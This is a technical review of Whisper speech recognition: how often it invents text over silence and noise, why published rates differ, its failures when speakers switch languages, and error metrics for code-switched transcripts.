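Clip length affects how often Whisper writes text more than the kind of sound does. When the Krakow team cut or extended their 200 clips, Whisper wrote text on 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. At their original lengths, these clips had produced text 70.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the whole collection, so the differences between lengths are more informative than the rates themselves. About 84% of the invented text at one and thirty seconds came from the thirty most common phrases, against 47% at ten and twenty seconds. Because Whisper pads short clips with silence, a one-second clip reaches the model as almost pure silence, while a thirty-second clip needs no padding. The paper does not explain the dip in between.

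The team then took 80 recordings of real speech, each about ten seconds long, that Whisper had already transcribed correctly, and added the same sounds before, after or on both sides of the speech. Combining every recording with every sound produced 416,000 files. They counted a transcript as hallucinated if it contained a loop or a phrase from a list of stock hallucinations.

| Length of each added sound | Noise only around the speech | Noise under the speech as well |
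|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Noise under the speech had almost no effect on the hallucination rate. Long stretches without speech raised it, and it rose noticeably once a file ran past 30 seconds and needed a second window. The paper suggests that the extra rules Whisper's program applies to long recordings may be the cause. Another possibility is that the second window often contains no speech, so Whisper is again transcribing an empty clip, this time with the previous sentence as context.

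These percentages are probably too low because the list leaves out phrases that are common in ordinary English, so an added "thank you" does not count. On the other hand, fixing the temperature at 0 stopped the program from escaping loops by retrying, which may be why about four in five of the detected cases were loops.

Loops also greatly increase the WER. On a similar set with new sounds, the WER was 104.8%, although Whisper had transcribed the sentences alone without error and the team detected hallucinations in only 21.3% of the files.

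Replacing the added noise with silence only slightly reduced the share of files on which Whisper hallucinated, from 21.1% to 17.1%, but it changed the kind of text Whisper invented. Stock phrases appeared in 67.5% of the detected cases with silence and 21.6% with noise, while loops appeared in 34.1% with silence and 80.3% with noise.

### Why published emission rates differ so much

Zolkepli tested 1,810 clips without speech and reported the rate in two ways, once for output with words and once for any output at all. The clips were 42 recordings of room tone at different volumes and lengths, 600 pieces of music, and 1,168 FSD50K clips with labels that ruled out voices. The figures for output with words were:

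| Clips | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (42) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music (600) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds (1,168) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

If any output counts as invented text, even a lone full stop, all nine figures become 100%. On silence, large-v3 wrote words on 26 of the 42 clips and only punctuation on the other 16. The gap between large-v3 and turbo on silence is only one clip. The music clips may include singing, so the third row is the better guide.

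Zolkepli writes that published rates for the same model and audio differ more than tenfold depending on whether the author counts words or any output. These figures suggest a smaller effect. For large-v3, the choice changes the rate by a factor of 1.6 on silence and by much less on music and other sounds.

UrbanSound8K allows a cleaner comparison, because three teams ran large-v3 on the same 8,732 clips:

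| Study | A clip counts if... | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the model writes anything | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | it passes Whisper's silence check | about 96% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | the model writes something and the no-speech probability is at most 0.6 | 76.08% |

Whisper's silence check rejects a window only if the no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability of the decoded text is low. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used the no-speech probability alone, so they rejected more clips. If the two teams' runs produced similar scores, about 24% of the clips had a high no-speech probability but only about 4% also had a low average log-probability, so the other 20% or so passed Whisper's check. For Whisper small, the gap between the two rules is wider, at about 67% against 12.33%.

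Moving the threshold also has a large effect. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied it for Whisper medium and found that the average rate over three collections of sounds was 13.08% at 0.4 and 42.75% at 0.7.

The 86.88% that Aparin and colleagues report for large-v3 is an average over UrbanSound8K, FSD50K and WHAM!, a collection of background noise. The average includes FSD50K clips that contain speech or music, so some of the text the model produced may be correct, but removing those clips only lowers the FSD50K rate from 75.0% to 73.6%.

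Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report the lowest figure, 21.35% for large-v3 on their own voice-free selection from FSD50K, far below the 73.6%. This figure is harder to trust because they give the same one for Whisper small, which may be a copying error.

The remaining figure, the Krakow team's 40.3%, counts only output with letters or digits, which lowers the rate a little. The team also left Whisper's other settings at their defaults, whereas Zolkepli ran the model without retries and let it choose the language. Clip length could also matter, because 84% of the Krakow clips came from AudioSet and last ten seconds, the length at which the team's own experiment found the fewest hallucinations.

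Beam search also affected the result in the Krakow team's tests on speech with added noise, where a beam of five raised the share of hallucinated files from 19.5% to 28.2%. With the wider beam, a smaller share of the hallucinations were loops, in line with Radford and colleagues' finding, but more of them were stock phrases.

### How often it happens in real recordings

Most recordings that people transcribe contain speech, so an emission rate on pure noise is a poor guide to how often users will see invented text. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections to find out which material produces it, and counted the clips whose transcripts had a long run of one token or had words where a voice activity detector found no speech.

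| Collection | Material | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube, heavy background noise | 4,376 | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings, distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Company conference calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio, unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
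| People's Speech, clean part | Read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

Whisper produced more than a hundred times as many failures on AudioSet as on GigaSpeech, though both include YouTube audio. GigaSpeech keeps only the stretches of its recordings where somebody speaks, which removes most of the places where Whisper would invent text. Researchers who test only on curated speech are therefore likely to conclude that the problem is tiny.

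The AudioSet figure is also relevant to the Krakow result. It is a share of all the clips, including those with people talking, so the rate on the voice-free ones is presumably higher than 54.70%. That is well above 40.3% on clips of the same length, so the decoding settings are a more likely cause of the difference than clip length.

Zolkepli's use of the Silero speech detector adds some uncertainty. Wang and colleagues report that one version of Silero correctly classifies only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds. Zolkepli's method misses invented text where Silero mistakes noise for speech, and counts correct words as failures where Silero misses faint speech.

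Zolkepli also found that all three OpenAI models output words on practically all of 4,421 real clips in which the detector found no speech. These clips came from a pool of recordings on which a model had already failed, and Zolkepli had found many of those recordings by running large-v3. The result is therefore nearly guaranteed for large-v3 and more informative about large-v2 and turbo.

### The AphasiaBank study and later tests

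Koenecke and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with their tests in the spring of 2023. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The clips were about one sentence long. The rate of invented text was 1.4%, far lower than on pure noise, as expected for clips that contained speech.

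To find invented text, the team ran each clip through Whisper twice. They picked out clips where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the reference, then checked these by hand. They acknowledge that this method misses any hallucination that came out the same both times. Stock phrases are probably the most likely to repeat, so the true rate was probably higher than 1.4%.

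The two runs produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, and the team judged 38% of them harmful. In 19% the invented text was violent, sexual or demeaning to a group, in 13% it included false names, relationships or illnesses, and in 8% it imitated a video presenter or pointed to a website. One speaker described a boy about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Another transcript directed readers to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency.

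Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia, at 1.7% of clips against 1.2% for the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses were the reason, because speakers with aphasia were silent for 41% of the average clip and the control group for 15%. The data support this only modestly. Within each group, clips with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the others, at 42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia and 16.2% against 15.4% for the controls. In the team's regression, going from 15% to 41% silence multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 1.3, while ten extra words in the clip multiply them by about 1.75.

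A hallucination rate of 1% per sentence adds up over a long recording. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, a 2024 post on a linguistics blog, calculates the chance that an interview of 100 clips contains no hallucination as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At the 1.7% rate for speakers with aphasia, the chance is about 18%. The calculation assumes that clips fail independently. If failures cluster in noisy recordings, as seems likely, more interviews will contain no hallucinations and the others will contain more on average.

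Hallucination rates tend to be high when counted per recording. The Swiss German study found invented sentences in 4 of 16 conversations. In one, an interviewee was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added a line about a beloved wife. In a report quoted by Language Log, the Associated Press said a researcher had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

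OpenAI's service improved during 2023. Koenecke and colleagues had selected 187 clips that produced hallucinations, and 312 of the 374 transcripts made from them that spring contained hallucinations. When the team retested the clips in December, only 12 still did. Some improvement is expected when researchers retest clips they chose for their failures, but chance cannot explain a drop this large. The team also reran 250 clips from the full set and found one new hallucination. They attribute the improvement to an update that OpenAI made in late November.

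*CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a version of Whisper modified for word-for-word transcripts produced no harmful hallucinations on the same problem recordings. The model did fall into loops on ten of them, but its developers removed the loops by deleting every token that lasted less than 50 milliseconds.

Newer versions of Whisper can insert more words than older ones. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) compared versions on recordings from a poetry archive at the University of Pennsylvania. As a share of the reference transcript, large-v2 inserted 1.0% extra words, turbo 2.9% and large-v3 5.6%. Some of this difference may be chance, because two runs with the same settings usually gave slightly different transcripts and different hallucinations.

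Koenecke and colleagues also ran problem clips through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the test favoured the other companies because it used only clips on which Whisper had already failed. Barański and colleagues have since tested seven recognisers on business calls and found that all of them hallucinated, in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. Those rates include single stray words such as "the", so they are not comparable with the 1.4%, but the problem is no longer specific to OpenAI and may never have been.

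## What Whisper does when a speaker changes language

Whisper has to choose one language for each window of audio before it writes the first word. When a speaker changes language within a window, Whisper usually transcribes the part in the chosen language well and either translates the other part or leaves it out. Whisper also invents text over silence, but there the cause is that the audio gives its decoder almost no information.

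### One clip, one language token

In an invented clip, a speaker says "mañana tengo una reunión con mi jefe" ("tomorrow I have a meeting with my boss") and continues in English, "and I haven't finished the slides". If the Spanish lasts 2.4 seconds and the English 2 seconds, Whisper's encoder produces about 120 vectors for the Spanish and 100 for the English. The other 1,280 vectors in the 30-second window cover padding.

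The vectors from Whisper's encoder contain enough information to show that a clip has two languages. In *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models*, Chi, Aldeneh and colleagues (2026) used the encoder of Whisper small to find mixed clips without transcribing them. Their method averaged an F1 of 0.798 across 14 language pairs, compared with 0.776 for a convolutional network. F1 combines the share of flagged clips that were mixed with the share of mixed clips that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

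But the encoder's layers also mix information between time steps, so the Spanish half of the clip changes the vectors for the English half. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper measured this effect in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*. They trained a simple classifier to identify the language from the vectors of Whisper large-v3's encoder, then applied it to recordings that change language once. The classifier gave the language of a part an average score of 0.89 out of 1 when the encoder processed that part alone, and 0.61 when it processed the whole recording.

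Recognisers without a language token have this problem too. Yanuka and colleagues also tested PhoneticXeus, which writes speech sounds instead of words and was trained without language labels. They measured how often it preserved sounds that exist in only one of the two languages being spoken, such as the English "r" in a sentence that is partly French. The share it preserved fell by 79% when both languages were in one recording. In one French and English sentence, it wrote a French "r" in "security". So removing Whisper's language token would probably not cure all its confusion between languages.

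The language token makes the decoder choose one language for the whole clip. In the invented clip, suppose the decoder picks Spanish and then writes "transcribe" as the task. It writes the first half without trouble. When its cross-attention reaches the English vectors, it can switch to English despite the Spanish token, translate the speech into Spanish ("y no he terminado las diapositivas"), or write the end token and stop.

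Whisper was trained on few examples of speakers switching languages. Radford and colleagues filtered out transcription examples in which the transcript did not match the language detected in the audio, so text after a Spanish language token was nearly always Spanish. A Spanish transcript with a few English words could still pass the filter, which may be why Whisper often transcribes a single borrowed word correctly. An English token, the "transcribe" token and Spanish speech should rarely have occurred together in training, and Whisper tends to write English when given that combination.

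### The language that Whisper does not pick

Yanuka and colleagues ran large-v3 with automatic language detection on two sets of mixed-language speech and scored each language's part separately. For the first set, they selected 288 SwitchLingua recordings in which bilingual speakers read sentences that switch exactly once between English and German, Spanish, French, Italian, Hindi or Korean. For the second, they made 300 clips of about eight seconds by joining halves of FLEURS recordings in two different languages.

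For comparison, the researchers transcribed each part of the SwitchLingua recordings alone. They compared the spliced halves with the same halves joined to speech from another speaker of the same language, so a change of voice cannot explain the difference.

| Measure | SwitchLingua | Spliced FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| WER without the other language | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| WER with both languages in one clip | 25.9% | 54.0% |
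| Change for the part in the picked language | −1.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Change for the other part | +22.3 points | +74.1 points |

Almost all of the extra errors fall on the part that is not in the language Whisper picked. On SwitchLingua, Whisper usually translated that part into the picked language. On the spliced clips it usually left that part out, and in 218 of 286 it wrote nothing for it. When the part is left out, the transcript reads fluently and gives no sign that the speaker said an equal amount in another language.

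The last two rows leave out 14 clips from each set in which Whisper picked a third language, mostly Urdu for Hindi speech. Urdu and Hindi sound alike but use different scripts, so the Urdu transcripts may largely match what was said and still be useless to a Hindi reader.

The WER on spliced clips rose for all 15 language pairs. It rose by 40 points on the 200 clips that contain no English, about the same as for the whole set, so the rise did not depend on English being one of the languages. The WER rose by 42 points in the first half of a clip and 36 in the second, so Whisper did not simply keep the language it heard first.

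The paper does not explain why Whisper translates in one set and drops speech in the other, but the sets differ in several ways. In SwitchLingua, the second part is usually short, in English, and part of what the same person is saying, so a translation finishes the sentence naturally. In the other set, the spliced halves are unrelated sentences. Radford and colleagues also found partial transcripts in Whisper's training data, which may have taught it to skip speech that does not fit with the rest. Clips that vary one of these differences at a time would test this guess.

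### Changing the language inside the encoder

These results show that Whisper loses the other language, but not that the language it picks causes the loss. To test this, Yanuka and colleagues directly changed the encoder's representation of language and examined what Whisper transcribed.

They averaged the encoder's vectors for each of 16 languages. The differences between 16 averages span 15 directions, out of the 1,280 dimensions each vector has. Moving a vector along those directions changes which language it resembles and leaves the rest of it alone. For speech in language A and a target language B, they replaced each vector *h* with

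*h* − P(*h*) + P(*c*)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the language directions, and *c* is the average vector for language B. They made this change in the last 11 of the encoder's 32 layers, on 2,345 recordings in 14 languages, each recording in one language only.

Before the edit, Whisper gave the correct language token an average probability of 96.3%. The edit lowered that probability by 44.7 percentage points and raised the probability of B's token by 20.1 points. Whisper picked B in 28% of the recordings, and in those it wrote the transcript in B. Some were translations, while others spelled out the sounds of A in B's script.

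Two controls show that the direction of the edit matters. Editing toward a third language, C, lowered the probability of A just as much, but it raised the probability of C by about 19 points and barely changed that of B. Shifting the vectors by the same amount in random directions lowered the probability of A by only 1.3 points.

The team then edited the encoder toward B again but manually set the decoder's language token to A. The transcript stayed in A, and its CER rose by only 0.02. The edited vectors evidently still contained nearly everything the decoder needed to transcribe the words. Whisper wrote them in the wrong language only when it had the wrong token.

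The experiment shows that the encoder's language directions influence which language token Whisper picks, and that the token largely decides the language of the transcript. The influence is partial, since Whisper picked B in only 28% of the recordings, and the experiment covers only one model. Every edited recording was in a single language and so had a correct token. A clip in two languages has no single correct token, and the experiment does not show that any token would make Whisper transcribe both languages correctly.

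These results do not show that blending in the encoder causes most of the lost speech. On the spliced clips, the classifier's score for a half's own language fell by only 0.11, to 0.88, when the other language was present. On SwitchLingua the score fell by 0.28, but the word error rate rose by only 10 points, compared with 39 on the spliced clips. If blending were the main cause, the larger fall in score should have come with the larger rise in errors. The encoder mostly kept the two halves of the spliced clips apart, but the decoder still transcribed only one of them.

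### Setting the token by hand

A user who knows which languages a recording contains can set the language token instead of having Whisper predict it. Chou, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Refining Framework for Enhancing ASR Using TTS-Synthesized Data*, tried this with large-v2 on ASCEND, a collection of spontaneous conversations in Mandarin and English. They tested the Mandarin token, the English token, and the average of the vectors that represent the two tokens in the decoder. Their error rate counts each Mandarin character and each English word as one unit.

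| Speech | Mandarin token | English token | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin only | 13.75% | 78.50% | 17.65% |
| English only | 101.54% | 27.20% | 29.63% |
| Both languages mixed | 22.69% | 80.61% | 21.90% |

On the mixed speech, which is mostly Mandarin, setting the language token to English instead of Mandarin raised the error rate by 58 points. With the Mandarin token, the error rate was only about 9 points higher on mixed speech than on pure Mandarin, and some of that difference may come from the recordings rather than the mixing. So large-v2 handles this kind of mixing fairly well with the token for the matrix language, but very badly with the token for the embedded one.

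The averaged token is less than one point better than the Mandarin token on mixed speech, which is too small a difference to matter much. Its advantage is that it avoids the large losses the wrong token causes on speech in a single language. Compared with the right token, the averaged token is about 4 points worse on pure Mandarin and 2 points worse on pure English, whereas the wrong token is 65 and 74 points worse.

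In *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that forces the language where it expects mostly Greek and detects it automatically elsewhere. They adopted this setup after finding that extra training on noisy Greek recordings improved a small model's Greek but made it worse at identifying English.

### Five language pairs in an office

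For *CoSE-E*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 1,212 requests of the kind employees make to IT and personnel departments, each mixing English with another language. They converted the requests to audio with a commercial speech synthesiser. They then ran eight recognisers on the audio, including Whisper large-v3-turbo, without specifying the language and with Whisper's translation task turned off.

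| Language mixed with English | Share of English | Whisper's WER | Lowest WER | Whisper's answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 35.8% | 16.1% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| French | 42.8% | 43.4% | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| Canadian French | 26.5% | 53.5% | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| German | 36.3% | 61.5% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| Mandarin | 10.4% | 149.4% | 4.0% | 51.5% |

The answer error rate is the share of simple questions about a request that a language model answers differently when given the recogniser's transcript instead of the reference transcript.

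Gupta and colleagues conclude that Whisper detects one language and translates the rest of the speech into English, even when translation is turned off. The four European pairs fit that explanation well, because translation changes most of the words but keeps most of the content. In German, for example, Whisper got the equivalent of six words in ten wrong, but the model still answered 91% of the questions the same way.

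Translation explains the Mandarin result less well. It can account for a WER above 100%, because an English version replaces every Mandarin word and often has more words than the original. It can also account for Whisper's CER of 252%, because English needs far more letters than Chinese needs characters. But the questions were in English, and a good English translation would have answered most of them. Half of the answers changed, so either the translations were poor or some of the output was something else, such as a loop or invented text. The team does not count these cases separately.

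The amount of mixing also does not explain why Whisper did better on some languages than others. Whisper did best on the Spanish requests, which change language most often (6.9 times on average), and worst on the Mandarin requests, which change 2.9 times and contain the least English. Within the French requests, each additional change multiplied the odds of at least one error by 1.42, after allowing for length, but within the Mandarin requests the number of changes had no detectable effect.

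The team told the recognisers the language of single-language requests but not of mixed ones, so Whisper's extra errors on mixed requests could come from the mixing, from automatic language detection, or from both. Withholding the language harmed the other recognisers much less. For the strongest and middling systems, mixing added roughly 2 to 10 points to the word error rate, depending on the system and the language pair. The synthetic speech has no background noise or hesitation, so Whisper would probably do worse with real callers.

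### Same script and different scripts

*CS-FLEURS* (Yan, Hamed and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of language pairs, covering 113 pairs across 52 languages. For the most natural part of the collection, GPT-4o combined parallel sentences in English and 14 other languages, and bilingual speakers checked the results and read them aloud. Speech synthesisers produced the rest. On the sentences that people read, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 19.8%, compared with 8.4% on the original single-language recordings.

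The average hides a large difference between languages that share a script and languages that do not:

| Test set | CER, same script | CER, different scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 languages with English, read by people | 7.32% | 32.33% |
| 16 languages with English, synthetic | 8.49% | 37.17% |
| 60 pairs without English as the matrix language, synthetic | 9.92% | 40.67% |
| 45 languages with English, joined from synthetic fragments | 28.26% | 51.62% |

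Whisper probably does struggle to write two scripts within one transcript, as Yan and colleagues suggest, but the figures overstate the difference. The seven languages in the first row with a different script from English are Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Russian and Telugu. Some of these are harder for Whisper than French or Spanish even without mixing, and the paper does not report the single-language CER for each group.

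CER also gives extra weight to embedded English words when the other language has a compact script. A reference for "I have a meeting tomorrow" could be 我明天有一个 meeting, which has six Chinese characters and seven Latin letters. If Whisper writes the Chinese word 会议 for "meeting", the alignment has two substitutions and five deletions, for a CER of 54%. Only one word has changed, and a Chinese reader would still understand the sentence.

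Whisper's translations of the same recordings suggest that it has little difficulty recognising what the speakers said. When Yan and colleagues had it translate into English, it scored 47.3 BLEU on the mixed-language sentences people read aloud and 30.2 on the single-language originals. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better. They attribute the improvement to the English already in the mixed sentences. Whisper has difficulty when it has to write both languages as spoken.

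### Does Whisper degrade gracefully?

Zolkepli writes that people who work with mixed speech choose Whisper because it "degrades gracefully" when the language changes partway through a clip, instead of locking to the language it detected first. The paper does not measure this. Its closest result is the WER on 4,694 clips of real Malaysian speech, with no language set by hand, which was 35.4% for large-v2 and 31.8% for both large-v3 and turbo. Zolkepli did not separate mixed-language clips from the rest, so these figures cannot show how much mixing affects WER.

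In the other experiments, large-v3 makes few errors when a speaker mixes English words into a language that uses the same script. Its CER of 7.3% on sentences read aloud is close to its level on single-language speech. Malay mixed with English fits this description, so Zolkepli's impression may well be right for much of the speech heard in Malaysia. It is less likely to hold for Malaysian sentences that also contain Mandarin or Tamil.

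The remark is wrong for longer stretches in a second language. On the spliced clips, large-v3 locked to one of the two languages and usually discarded the other. Zolkepli is correct that Whisper does not always keep the first language, but losing the first sentence is as bad for the speaker as losing the second.

The effects of the model version and the language setting are harder to separate. Large-v2 did far better on real conversations in Mandarin and English than turbo did on clean synthetic requests. *CS-Dialogue* (2025) presents 104 hours of spontaneous Mandarin-English conversation and tests large-v2 on 1,041 mixed utterances. The model's error rate was 30.45% on the characters and words next to a change of language and 13.90% on the rest, which works out at about 16% overall, not counting insertions. Real conversation should be harder than synthetic speech, so something else must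 account for turbo's WER of 149%.

The language setting is one possible explanation. Chou and colleagues found that the wrong language token alone can raise large-v2's error rate above 80% on this kind of speech. Running both versions on the same mixed-language recordings, first with the token set by hand and then with Whisper choosing it, would show whether the setting is the cause.

*CS-Dialogue* also shows errors that the language the model picks does not fully explain. All twelve systems had a higher error rate next to a change of language than elsewhere, and the errors there were more often wrong words than missing ones. For large-v2, the characters and words next to a change made up about 13% of the total but had about a quarter of the errors. Blending in the encoder could cause errors like these, since a word at the boundary is right beside the other language.

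### Which of these outputs are hallucinations

Whether these failures count as hallucinations depends on the definition. The table applies the sound-only rule from HALAS, the version of that rule that also accepts a relation in meaning, and Kuang and colleagues' broad definition.

| Output | Sound only | Sound or meaning | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other part, translated | Hallucination | No | Hallucination |
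| The other part, left out | No | No | Only if most of the speech is missing |
| Speech spelled out in the wrong script | No | No | Hallucination |
| A similar-sounding wrong word at a change of language | No | No | No |
| A sentence that nobody spoke in any language | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |

By the definition used here, only the last row is a hallucination, because a translated half is still based on what the speaker said. None of the mixed-speech experiments measured how often Whisper invents a sentence. Whisper probably does invent sentences in mixed speech, and Gupta and colleagues' Mandarin results may include some, but a high WER is not evidence of it.

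The definition of hallucination can reverse the comparison between Yanuka and colleagues' two sets. If researchers judged by sound alone, most of the failures on SwitchLingua would be hallucinations, because Whisper usually translated there. On the spliced clips, Whisper wrote nothing for the other half in 218 of 286 cases, so at most 68 clips (24%) could contain a translated or invented half. The spliced set would therefore have the lower hallucination rate, even though Whisper's WER there was twice as high.

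## Counting errors and hallucinations in code-switched transcripts

Word error rate (WER) has two weaknesses that matter most on mixed-language speech. It counts only one reference transcript as correct, although bilingual people write the same sentence in different ways. It also weights every word equally, so the matrix language, which usually supplies most of the words, largely determines the score. Researchers have proposed several replacements, which score wrong words more fairly but are poor at detecting invented ones.

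### Several correct transcripts

When a Hindi speaker says "meeting", a transcriber can correctly write the word in Latin script or in Devanagari, as मीटिंग. Chinese has a similar problem with traditional and simplified characters. On the Mandarin-English office requests in *CoSE-E*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote traditional characters where the references had simplified ones. Converting the output to simplified characters cut its WER from 16.7% to 9.0% without changing any words.

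Careful human transcribers also differ. *VAANI BENCHMARK V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) has three independent transcripts for each of 5,050 clips of spontaneous Hindi from 102 districts of India. After the team removed annotation marks and punctuation, the three versions still differed for 75.5% of clips. Scoring one set of transcripts against another gave a WER between 10.4% and 13.3%, so a person who transcribed every clip properly could appear to get one word in nine wrong.

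The team then aligned each recogniser's output with all three references and accepted a word if it matched any of them. Across ten systems, the average WER fell from 24.8% with one reference to 17.8% with three. For Whisper large-v3, it fell from 32.8% with the most favourable single set to 26.4% with all three. The systems' ranking did not change, so extra references matter more for judging a recogniser's accuracy than for choosing between recognisers.

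Where three references are too expensive, researchers can convert the text to a common form before scoring. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, describes one score that converts everything to the same script and another that compares pronunciations. Neither score penalises a system for writing "meeting" in Devanagari. That is fair if readers know both scripts, but it hides a serious error if they don't. *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali-English podcasts, therefore reports a separate script confusion rate, which includes English words written in Devanagari.

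### The matrix language dominates the average

Researchers who study mixed Mandarin and English speech usually report a mixed error rate (MER), as Chou and colleagues do for Whisper. MER is the number of edits divided by the number of units in the reference transcript, counting each Mandarin character and each English word as one unit.

MER solves the problem of what to count, but the language with more units still dominates the score. In an extreme case, *Pronunciation Generation for Foreign Language Words* (2022) tested a recogniser that had only a Chinese pronunciation dictionary. It got every English word wrong and still had an MER of 29.15%, because its error rate on Chinese was 21.5%. Whisper's scores show the same effect. *Improving Code Switching with Supervised Fine Tuning and GELU Adapters* (2025) reports that a large Whisper model had an error rate of 21.2% on the Chinese in the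 ASCEND conversations and 55.1% on the English, but 25.5% on the two combined, so English must have made up only about 13% of the units.

The point-of-interest error rate (PIER) leaves out the matrix language. Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *PIER*, mark the words that matter, normally those in the embedded language, and count only the errors at those positions:

PIER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

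Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the substitutions, deletions and insertions at the marked words, and *N* is the number of marked words.

Ugan and colleagues introduced PIER to show that training can improve a model's WER while making it worse at code-switching. They fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on monolingual recordings, then tested it with automatic language detection on mixed-language conversations. The overall error in the table is WER for the first two collections and MER for the two parts of SEAME, a Mandarin-English speech collection.

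| Test set | Overall error, before and after | PIER, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher (Spanish-English) | 29.4% → 27.9% | 36.4% → 50.8% |
| ArzEn (Arabic-English) | 52.8% → 39.7% | 59.0% → 57.2% |
| SEAME, "man" part | 31.0% → 36.1% | 58.7% → 72.5% |
| SEAME, "sge" part | 53.8% → 52.9% | 64.5% → 68.5% |

WER and PIER moved in opposite directions on Fisher and on one part of SEAME. Both improved on ArzEn, and both got worse on the other part of SEAME. The paper calls the effect general across datasets and languages, which is a stronger claim than these four results support. The team also removed single-language utterances before calculating PIER, so the two scores cover different clips. Still, PIER rose 14 points on Fisher while WER fell, which is a good reason to report both.

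Researchers can also calculate PIER separately for different kinds of switching. Some speakers mix languages inside a word, for example by adding an Arabic ending to an English verb. On ArzEn, large-v3 had a PIER of 49.5% on whole English words and 105.7% on these mixed words.

### Four measures on one sentence

Switch-localised error measures how accurately a system transcribes speech around language changes. The simplest version is the switch-entry token error rate, the share of words at the start of each new stretch of language that the system gets wrong or leaves out. A wider version also includes the neighbouring words.

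The answer error rate (AER) measures whether a transcript preserves the content. One language model writes questions from the reference, a second answers them from the reference and again from the recogniser's transcript, and a third compares the answers. AER is the share of questions whose answers differ.

In an invented example, a speaker says 这个 deadline 是周五 ("this deadline is Friday"). The reference has six units, five Chinese characters and one English word. Only "deadline" counts for PIER. The switch-entry units are "deadline" and 是 ("is"), where the speaker returns to Chinese. Suppose the AER questions are "What is the speaker talking about?" and "Which day does the speaker give?"

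| Output | What went wrong | MER | PIER | Switch-entry error | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 这个 deadline 是周四 | Wrong day (Thursday) | 17% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 这个 headline 是周五 | Mishearing | 17% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 这个是周五 | English word dropped | 17% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 这个期限是周五 | English word translated | 33% | 100% or 200% | 50% | 0% |
| this deadline is Friday | Chinese translated | 83% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
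| 这个 deadline 是周五谢谢观看 | "Thanks for watching" added | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row has two possible PIERs because 期限 ("deadline") has two characters. One character replaces the English word and the other is an insertion, which may fall at the marked position or outside it, depending on how the program aligns the two texts.

Only MER detects the hallucination in the last row. The switch-entry rate does not count inserted words. PIER excludes these insertions because they follow a Chinese word, but it does count insertions after the final word of a sentence when that word is marked. If the speaker had ended on "deadline", the same invented phrase would have produced a PIER of 400%. AER misses the hallucination because its questions come from the reference, so none of them cover a sentence the speaker never said.

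The fifth row shows a different weakness. A recogniser that translates everything into English gets the English words right, so its PIER is excellent. When Ugan and colleagues set large-v3's language token to English on ArzEn, its WER rose from 52.8% to 103.8% while its PIER fell from 59.0% to 38.8%, probably because the model wrote English where the speakers used Arabic. A low PIER is therefore reassuring only if the error rate on the matrix language is also low.

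### Scoring answers instead of words

Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) introduced AER in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* and tested it on English. On recordings of parliamentary speeches, moving from Whisper medium to Whisper large cut WER from 36.6% to 19.0%, but AER only from 47.4% to 43.5%. They suggest that recognisers of every size tend to get the less frequent words wrong, and that language models often cannot correct those words. On clean audiobook speech, Whisper large had a WER of 4.4% and an AER of 25.4%, a surprising number of changed answers for so few wrong words. Noise in the method may also contribute to the high AER, but the paper gives no AER for a perfect transcript, which would show how often the language models' answers change even without recognition errors.

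For *CoSE-E*, Gupta and colleagues wrote three questions per request, aimed at details a support system would need, and human annotators accepted at least 97.5% of them. Running the answering model again changed the verdict on 0.4% to 1.0% of questions in the four European language pairs, so differences of several points between systems are meaningful but differences of half a point are not. Qwen3-Omni had an AER of 2.7% on the Spanish requests and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had 3.3%, a gap of about five questions out of 777.

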